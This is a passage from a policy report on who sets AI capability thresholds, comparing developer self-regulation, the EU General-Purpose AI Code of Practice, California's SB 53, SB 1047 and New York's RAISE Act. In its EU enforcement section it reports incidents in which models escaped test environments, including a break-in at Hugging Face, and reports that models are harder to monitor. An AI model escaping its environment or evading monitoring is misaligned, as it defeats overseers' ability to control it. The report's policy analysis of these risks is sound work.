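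Estlund's question is equally hard for the critics to answer. Newman and colleagues want academics, public-interest researchers and civil society groups to help set thresholds, but nobody elected these people either. A biologist at a university knows no more than a biologist at Anthropic about how many deaths are worth risking. The university biologist has less money at stake, which makes her a more credible judge of evidence but doesn't give her a mandate to set thresholds.

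Democratic theorists often say a mandate should come from the people a decision affects, and the all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests are affected. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on which option wins, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible option might affect, but Goodin concluded that this would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything.

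That conclusion is accurate for a threshold on help with pandemic pathogens, which affects the whole world, even though it seems absurd for a decision about a local road. But no institution exists in which the whole world could vote, and many of those affected are children or not yet born. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), proposed giving people influence in proportion to their stakes. This would give the people who live beside a road the most say over it, but it helps much less with a pandemic threshold, because nearly everyone's life is at stake.

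The all-affected principle therefore counts against a company that decides alone, since its staff and shareholders are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. But it does not identify anyone who could fully replace the company. The US Congress answers to roughly 4% of the world's population, and governments have other weaknesses in setting thresholds. The principle is more useful for comparing candidates than for choosing one. By this standard, a body that answers to some of the affected people is better than one that answers to almost none, and it is better still if it must also hear from the rest.

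### The case for leaving it to developers

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, is one of the best-known defenders of letting industry write the rules. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, he thinks developers should be free to innovate without prior permission, and government should only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning standards and codes that no court enforces. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further, saying that no one in government "can or should" try to work out how to regulate AI, so the companies causing the disruption must frame the rules. Both positions concern AI rules in general, which include capability thresholds.

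The main argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they have the evidence. They can test a model before anyone else has seen it, remove its safeguards to see what it can do, and read records of how people use it. They also employ the specialists. A commentary in Fortune (2026) favours outside oversight but concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. The *Los Angeles Times* commentary on nuclear power argues that self-regulation worked there because the industry supplied the best experts, and warns that review by people who do not know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". Its writer sits on an advisory board of the nuclear industry's own inspection body.

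This is a strong argument for letting developers draft threat models and tests, but a weak one for letting them choose the tolerated risk. A virologist can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how many lives that help is worth. Developers do have knowledge relevant to that decision, such as the downsides of a delay and the uncertainty of their tests, but they can share it with whoever makes the decision. The nuclear example fits this division. The same commentary distinguishes learning about novel risks, which the industry's inspection body does well, from imposing binding rules and penalties, a different function of regulation.

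Developers can also revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. In July 2026 Hyperdimensional warned that a safety standard published by the US administration the next day might well be irrelevant by September. A threshold written into a statute could leave companies testing for last year's dangers. But a company can loosen a threshold as quickly as it can tighten one, and Anthropic needed no one else's consent to withdraw its pause pledge. Speed also matters more for updating tests, which may be useless within months, than for deciding how many deaths to risk, because the number people are willing to accept does not change with each new model.

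Another defence is that developers acted when no law existed, and it would be strange to blame Anthropic for not waiting for one in 2023. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which argued for regulation, called self-regulation "an important first step". The paper, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, added that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection without government intervention.

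The defence justifies acting only for the time being. A passer-by may direct traffic after a crash until the police arrive, but has no claim to the job afterwards. Yet temporary rules tend to last. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* observes that governments sometimes turn an industry's voluntary rules into law, even though no democratic process shaped them. A company that writes the first thresholds may therefore influence which harms the law later recognises. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes a similar complaint about Google's proposal for an industry-funded regulator, arguing that Google helps to define what counts as an AI problem when it recommends rules. Khan argues that Meta's experiments in self-governance from about 2018 seemed intended mainly to forestall government scrutiny, and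 that jury trials have since revealed that the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

The companies themselves no longer claim that self-regulation is enough. In September 2026, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) asked on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release. Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) replies that the industry is happy with regulation "as long as it's regulation it has designed". That may be unfair to some executives, but a company can ask for testing and still keep for itself the choice of how much risk to tolerate.

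Finally, a company that publishes its thresholds exposes itself to criticism. Most of the faults described in the previous section came to light because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their rules. Critics who attack only the companies that publish may discourage others from publishing. Companies therefore deserve credit for publishing their thresholds, but this does less to establish their standing to set them, because a critic who finds a flaw must still persuade the company to fix it.

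### Outside authorship or outside accountability?

Under this argument, a developer needs authority from outside, but an outsider does not necessarily have to write the threshold. A legislature could authorise companies to write their own thresholds and have someone else approve or review them, much as governments let professions draft their own codes of conduct. Newman and colleagues go further and want independent bodies to help identify thresholds and put them into practice, as well as verify whether a model has crossed one.

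Accountability alone can achieve something if the outsider has real power. Meta set up its Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, and the board has binding legal authority to overrule the company, according to Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, whose writer helped design the board. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in were in a much weaker position. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reports one panellist's account that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 in credits from OpenAI for using its models.

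*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends several partly independent centres of control that monitor one another, including the laboratories, large investors, and the hospitals and banks that use the models. A pension fund can sell its shares and a hospital can refuse a product, so this arrangement would put some pressure on a company even where no regulator has the power to stop it. But neither the fund nor the hospital would represent everyone at risk.

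Holding developers accountable for the risk they tolerate means very little if they set the limit themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, experts outside the labs would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk "within acceptable bounds", in the words of the *Fortune* commentary. If each company sets those bounds, the experts can check only whether it has met its own standard, and a company that tolerates a great deal of risk can pass. If the experts set them, Estlund's question applies to the experts. The choice of harms raises the same problem, since an auditor who checks a company against its own thresholds will not fault it for a danger it left out.

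The factual decisions are different, because an outsider with access to the evidence can discover that a company has got them wrong. A developer could draft the threat model, the capability level and the test without losing much legitimacy, provided someone independent could reject them. The British nuclear industry works roughly like this. Ziosi and colleagues note that a public body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets the limits on the risk of death mentioned earlier. The plant's operator writes the safety case for its reactor, and the regulator can refuse permission to run it. Frontier AI has no equivalent limits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk.

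## What did the EU Code of Practice take out of developers' hands?

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models no longer decide for themselves whether to assess and limit large-scale risks, because the AI Act has required them to do so since 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it must set thresholds in advance, justify them and send them to a regulator, but they still choose how much risk to accept.

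### The legal duty and the compute threshold

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (CSET, 2025). The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation or how much risk may remain.

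The 10^25 compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days (10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds). A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities. The Commission decides in both cases, so a provider cannot avoid the duties by judging its own model harmless.

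The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter warned that this compute threshold was becoming outdated. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. According to estimates, hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them well behind the most capable. The experts urged the Commission to update the figure, create a quick way for providers to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. Otherwise, the regulator would have to divide its attention among many models that pose little unusual danger.

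Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", but according to the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The regulator can therefore still find that a company that followed the Code has broken the law.

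### How the Code was written

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They received input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the 13 led the Safety and Security chapter, which covers thresholds. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, and researchers such as Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who also publish on thresholds.

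The experts released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants could comment on the third in a survey and in working-group meetings, and model providers also had their own workshops, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting and civil society had far fewer chances to influence it.

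Only the developers could tell the drafters whether a testing procedure would work inside their companies, so the drafters had good reason to consult them closely about tests. The developers had no such advantage in judging how much risk the public should bear, but they kept that decision. This does not prove that lobbying was the cause. The Act contains no figure for acceptable risk, and the drafters wrote that they had faced "challenging legal constraints".

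The drafters clearly retreated on key performance indicators, which earlier versions included and which the regulator could have used to measure how well a company was meeting its commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them in favour of sharper reporting duties and warned readers not to expect them in the final text. That draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final chapter has ten, though the drafters may have merged some instead of cutting them.

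There is less evidence that the drafters ever planned to set the level of acceptable risk themselves. A draft from before May 2025, as summarised by the legal information service Lexis+, already let companies define their own criteria but required them to separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers, so each company would have had to name a level of risk it would not accept. Under the final chapter, a company instead explains how its tiers show whether a risk is acceptable, but in both versions the company decides where the limit is.

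### What a signatory must do

The table applies the chapter to the seven decisions that go into a capability threshold.

| Decision | What the chapter fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harms | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and a process for finding others | Which other risks are systemic |
| 2. Tolerated risk | The provider must state and justify its criteria | The level |
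| 3. Threat model | Written scenarios for each risk, and state-of-the-art modelling | The content of the scenarios |
| 4. Capability level | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | Where each tier lies |
| 5. Test | State-of-the-art evaluations, normally with independent outside evaluators | Which tests and which evaluators |
| 6. Safeguards | They must withstand people who try to defeat them | Which safeguards go with which tier |
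| 7. Declaration | A safety margin, and a reasoned report to the regulator | Whether the risk is acceptable |

The biggest decision the Code took from developers is which harms to assess. According to CSET, every signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. Three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk, the drafters included the closely related risk of harmful manipulation in this list, and OpenAI signed the Code. A company that relies on the Code can no longer drop any of the four on the grounds that it is too remote or too hard to measure.

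Outside these four, providers have much more discretion. They must consider risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but they decide which of these are systemic. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, criticised emerging best practices in AI safety for often leaving out fundamental rights or treating them as purely technical. For risks that don't suit tiers, such as discrimination, the chapter permits other "appropriate" criteria. This avoids forcing every harm onto a capability scale, but makes it harder to tell when a company has failed.

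For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), permits estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in numbers. It also calls for "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". This standard may be hard to enforce, since the workshop on risk modelling described earlier found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

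The Code calls these thresholds systemic risk tiers. A provider must define them "in terms of model capabilities", though it may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier "that has not been reached by the model", so a provider always has a threshold ahead of it. The provider must also describe which safeguards each tier would require. Finally, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the regulator some warning.

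None of this determines how strict a tier must be. In the earlier example of ten groups trying to release a pathogen, one company might treat a model as unacceptable once it raises each group's chance of success by a tenth, while another might wait until the model doubles that chance. Both tiers are equally measurable, and each could be one that the company's current model hasn't reached, but the second company tolerates ten times as much added risk. It would have to justify its choice in writing, but the chapter gives no number to judge that justification against.

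The provider compares its findings with the tiers and must leave a safety margin to allow for improvements after the test, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A company that would not accept a doubling of each group's chance might therefore act when its tests show an increase of 60%. The drafters required a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but did not fix its size, and neither did Anthropic in its 2024 revision.

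Signatories may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For Anthropic, which has signed the Code, this looks stricter than its own policy, which makes its promises to pause depend on competitors. The Code's measure has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. However, Anthropic also writes the criteria for what is acceptable, and it could argue that a model adds little to risks that other companies' models already create. The regulator would then have to decide whether that argument was good enough.

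The chapter also affects who makes these judgments inside a company. A provider meets the rules on responsibility if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk is not also in charge of research or products. This reduces one conflict of interest, but the executive still works for a company that wants to release the model.

### What the regulator and the public see

A signatory gives its full safety framework to the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, within five business days of approving it internally. Before releasing a model, the company also writes a report with "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and an account of whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,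 so that officials can check how the company interpreted the results.

The AI Office does not have to approve any of this before release. Companies must send it the report "by the time they place a model on the market". If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. A model could therefore be in use for three weeks before officials have the full report.

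Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company chooses the evaluators, explains its choice to the AI Office and passes on their available reports. The evaluators' results inform the company's decision but do not bind it.

The public learns less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details. CSET criticised this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. California's law goes further and requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Signatories to the Code must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, which resembles the "how, if at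 all" wording of the Seoul commitments. The Code lists surveys and consultations with ordinary people as optional ways to gather information about a risk, but companies don't have to ask anyone outside what level of risk they would accept.

### Does setting the tiers in advance restrain a company?

According to CSET's analysis, "providers get to determine the level of risk they deem acceptable themselves". But the analysis considers it critical that they define risk tiers in advance, because this stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This is an improvement on letting a company decide only after it has seen the test results and counted the cost of a delay.

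But CSET somewhat overstates the protection. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, lets a company update its framework "as appropriate" and gives it until two weeks before a model goes on the market to confirm the framework. A company that saw a model approaching a tier could in principle move the tier and release the model soon afterwards. It would have to record in a changelog how and why it made the change, send the new version to the AI Office, and keep the framework at least as good as the state of the art. These requirements make a convenient change visible and open to challenge, but they do not prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly reworded their thresholds, which suggests that companies will want to make such changes.

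### Who signed, and who refused

About 26 companies signed the code in the first weeks, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the smaller signatories do not train models large enough for the safety chapter to apply.

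Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The complaint about scope has some basis, since the Act contains nothing as detailed as the Code's rules on tiers and safety margins. But that detail also makes the Code useful to a company that wants to know what the regulator expects. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, have not signed either.

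A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced systemic risks, and it could do so without using tiers. Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail. The Code may influence these companies too, because officials will probably compare their submissions with those of signatories.

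### Can the AI Office reject a company's tier?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which Christoph describes as escalating. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

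Neither the Act nor the Code gives the AI Office a procedure for approving or vetoing a tier, but it can probably reject one indirectly. Signatories have promised to set "appropriate" tiers and to justify how these keep risks acceptable, and the Act itself requires them to reduce systemic risks. If officials thought a company had set a biological tier far too high, they could treat this as a breach of that legal duty and order the company to do more. They would have to show that the risk was excessive, though the law sets no numerical limit, and the company could challenge the order in the EU's courts. An order would be easier to defend if the company had ignored its own tier or its tests were plainly inadequate.

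A company can also offer commitments during what the Act calls a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them legally binding. The company could agree this way to a stricter tier than the one it had chosen, and could not then loosen it on its own. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

The law also gives a role to a scientific panel of independent experts. It has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office may then evaluate the model even if the provider has reported nothing wrong. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model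 trained with less than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk. The panel's members answer to neither the companies nor the voters. The panel cannot change a company's tiers, order an evaluation or stop a release, so its influence depends on whether officials act on its advice.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients.

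On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Officials asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

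These incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape before release. Lawyers dispute the point, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) includes evaluation before release among the Commission's new powers.

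Signatories of the Code have promised to apply their criteria during development as well as after release. If the Act covers only models on the market, though, the AI Office might be unable to enforce that promise during development, when some of the most dangerous capabilities first appear. OpenAI made its finding about Astra while the model was still unreleased, and Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research concerns what a model does inside the company.

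By early December, press and legal accounts described only requests for information, and no fines, formal evaluations or orders against a company's tiers. Virkkunen said that enforcement always begins with requests and that investigations could follow. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the stronger powers too, in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those claims.

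That capacity is small. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the whole team that implements the Act. They also called for much higher pay and faster hiring, because people who can judge a frontier model's test results can usually find work at the companies that develop such models. According to Christoph, a more recent report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation that also signed the open letter, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

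## What did California's SB 53 change, and how do New York and Illinois differ?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Shortly before he signed it, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that it would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. Like the EU Code, SB 53 lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is compulsory and sets numerical thresholds for the harms it covers.

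### The harms in the statute

The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

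- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded harm from lawful federal government activity and from information people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

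These definitions partly remove developers' control over the first of the seven decisions, which harms count. A company covered by the law cannot easily drop cyberattacks from its framework the way OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. But California's list, unlike the EU Code's, omits manipulation, so SB 53 does not reverse OpenAI's choice. The single-incident rule also excludes harms that build up across separate incidents. If a model helped a hundred poisoners who each killed ten people, 1,000 people would die without any one incident reaching the limit.

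The figures of 50 people and $1 billion cover only severity, and a risk threshold also needs a probability. Suppose a model might contribute to an attack that kills 60 people. If the yearly chance of the attack is 1 in 100, the expected toll is 0.6 deaths a year, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the toll is 0.0006. The statute requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no number for where between these a risk becomes material. It also does not forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

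SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. For pathogens, the legislature has decided that an outbreak with more than 50 victims counts as catastrophic. The company still decides how much a model must help someone cause such an outbreak before the safeguards change, and which test would show that it helps that much.

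In SB 53, the phrase "expert-level assistance" is only part of the definition of harm, and the law does not automatically require safeguards when a model can give such help. Still, the phrase comes close to a capability level written by legislators, and it resembles Anthropic's threshold for models that can substitute for scarce experts. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. Legislators merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk late in the process, according to a September 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

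### Who has to publish thresholds

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would reach the EU's figure in 29 days and California's in about 290. Later training also counts toward the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

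Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework. This means a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but they can keep their thresholds secret or have none.

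The revenue test spares small companies a burden, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors could use more than 10^26 operations to train a model before it had sold anything. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation might then be needed.

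From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature can accept or ignore its advice. The Department is not required to review the figure of 50 people or the thresholds that companies write, so the statute's only regular review concerns who is covered.

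### What California can punish

Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer, for up to $1 million per violation. The four grounds are failing to publish or submit a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework.

The last ground changes the frameworks most, because it lets the state enforce the rules a developer writes for itself, for as long as they remain in force. Before SB 53, a company that broke its published policy faced mainly embarrassment. Now, if a company promises certain filters for any model that crosses its biological threshold and then releases such a model without them, the state can take it to court.

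A weak framework is much harder to punish. The Attorney General could object to one that left out a required topic, such as thresholds or cybersecurity, or that misled readers about the danger. But a company that covers every topic and openly states a very lax threshold has complied, because SB 53 doesn't require the threshold to keep risk below any particular level.

Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one company promises to halt if its model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, and another promises to act on "meaningful uplift". Tests then show that each model multiplies the chance by 2.1, and both companies carry on. The first has clearly broken its framework and could be penalized, while the second may avoid a penalty by arguing that the uplift was not meaningful.

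A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could loosen a threshold and release a model before publishing either. A court might still hold it to the older published version, since SB 53 doesn't say which one applies in the meantime. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, which could reveal that something had changed.

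A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Penalties for several violations could add up to more. But a company deciding whether to delay a profitable release would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

The state first has to find out about a violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the Office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 gives the Office no power to test a model, demand a developer's full evidence or stop a release.

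The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That somewhat understates the value of the mandatory reports. But a company is unlikely to report that it has misread its own test results, so employees may often be the best source of information about such errors. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents from retaliation if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Their reports, the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are all exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office must publish information about incidents every year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

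### What SB 1047 would have given the state

A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

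Under SB 1047, developers would still have written their own safety protocols and capability levels. But a company that followed its protocol could still have broken the law if a court found the remaining risk unreasonable. The bill would have let courts make the final decision on how much risk to tolerate, which SB 53 leaves to the company. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a company to stop.

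A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved state regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should examine them. The state would also have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. This would have given a public body more influence over the tests and safeguards than any California agency now has.

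The case for a standard of reasonableness is that courts already use it to judge drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and that a judge or jury has no stake in whether a model is released. It also avoids fixing a number that might soon be out of date. However, courts usually learn what is reasonable from many similar accidents, and frontier AI has had few. A developer could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable, and if a model helped cause a pandemic, a ruling would come too late for the victims.

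Newsom objected that SB 1047 picked out models by their size and cost and paid too little attention to how people used them. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it also applies to SB 53, which starts from 10^26 operations too. The two bills differ mainly in what happens to the companies they cover.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its "trust but verify" approach became the basis of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and others, explains the reasoning behind the approach and offers guidance on putting it into practice.

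Singer and his coauthors begin with a dilemma about evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, lawmakers trust them to design their own ways of managing risk but require them to disclose the results. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned.

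This reasoning works for threat models and tests, which can be corrected with evidence, and to some extent for capability levels. If every large company publishes its biological threshold, legislators can compare them, see which is the most lax and ask why. But California has also trusted the companies to decide how much risk to tolerate, and it has no standard to check those decisions against.

The verification half is also less developed than the trust half. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were, but does not require them to use any. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that it should not be the last. They write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

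They also say that how much detail frameworks should contain is one of the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. A framework that names a test and a pass mark lets outsiders check whether the company kept its word. But too much detail could tie the company to an obsolete test or help attackers find gaps in its safeguards. One compromise would be to publish the capability level and the reasoning behind it, but give sensitive test questions only to officials.

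SB 53 gives California few means to insist on this. It doesn't require the description to be detailed, and the only regulations it expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to write concern federal incident-reporting rules that could replace California's. In practice, the standard may therefore depend on which descriptions the Attorney General is prepared to challenge as noncompliant.

The experts who advise on these questions also move between government and industry. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had joined the Office of Emergency Services and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the *California Report*, had joined Anthropic. These moves suggest that a state looking for people to verify companies' claims will often recruit from the same small group as the companies. They are not evidence of bias, because both writers did the work before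 they moved.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Like SB 1047, it would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2026 lawmakers replaced much of it with California's text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and the final version adopted California's test of who is covered. Enforcement will begin in January 2027, which gives developers more time to prepare, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

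New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps two features that California's law lacks. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles its thresholds, and it allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write rules to implement the law. The office may consider requiring further reporting or publication, so it could probably make companies explain their capability levels more fully. It would have a much weaker legal basis for setting those levels itself, since the statute refers to thresholds that the developer uses.

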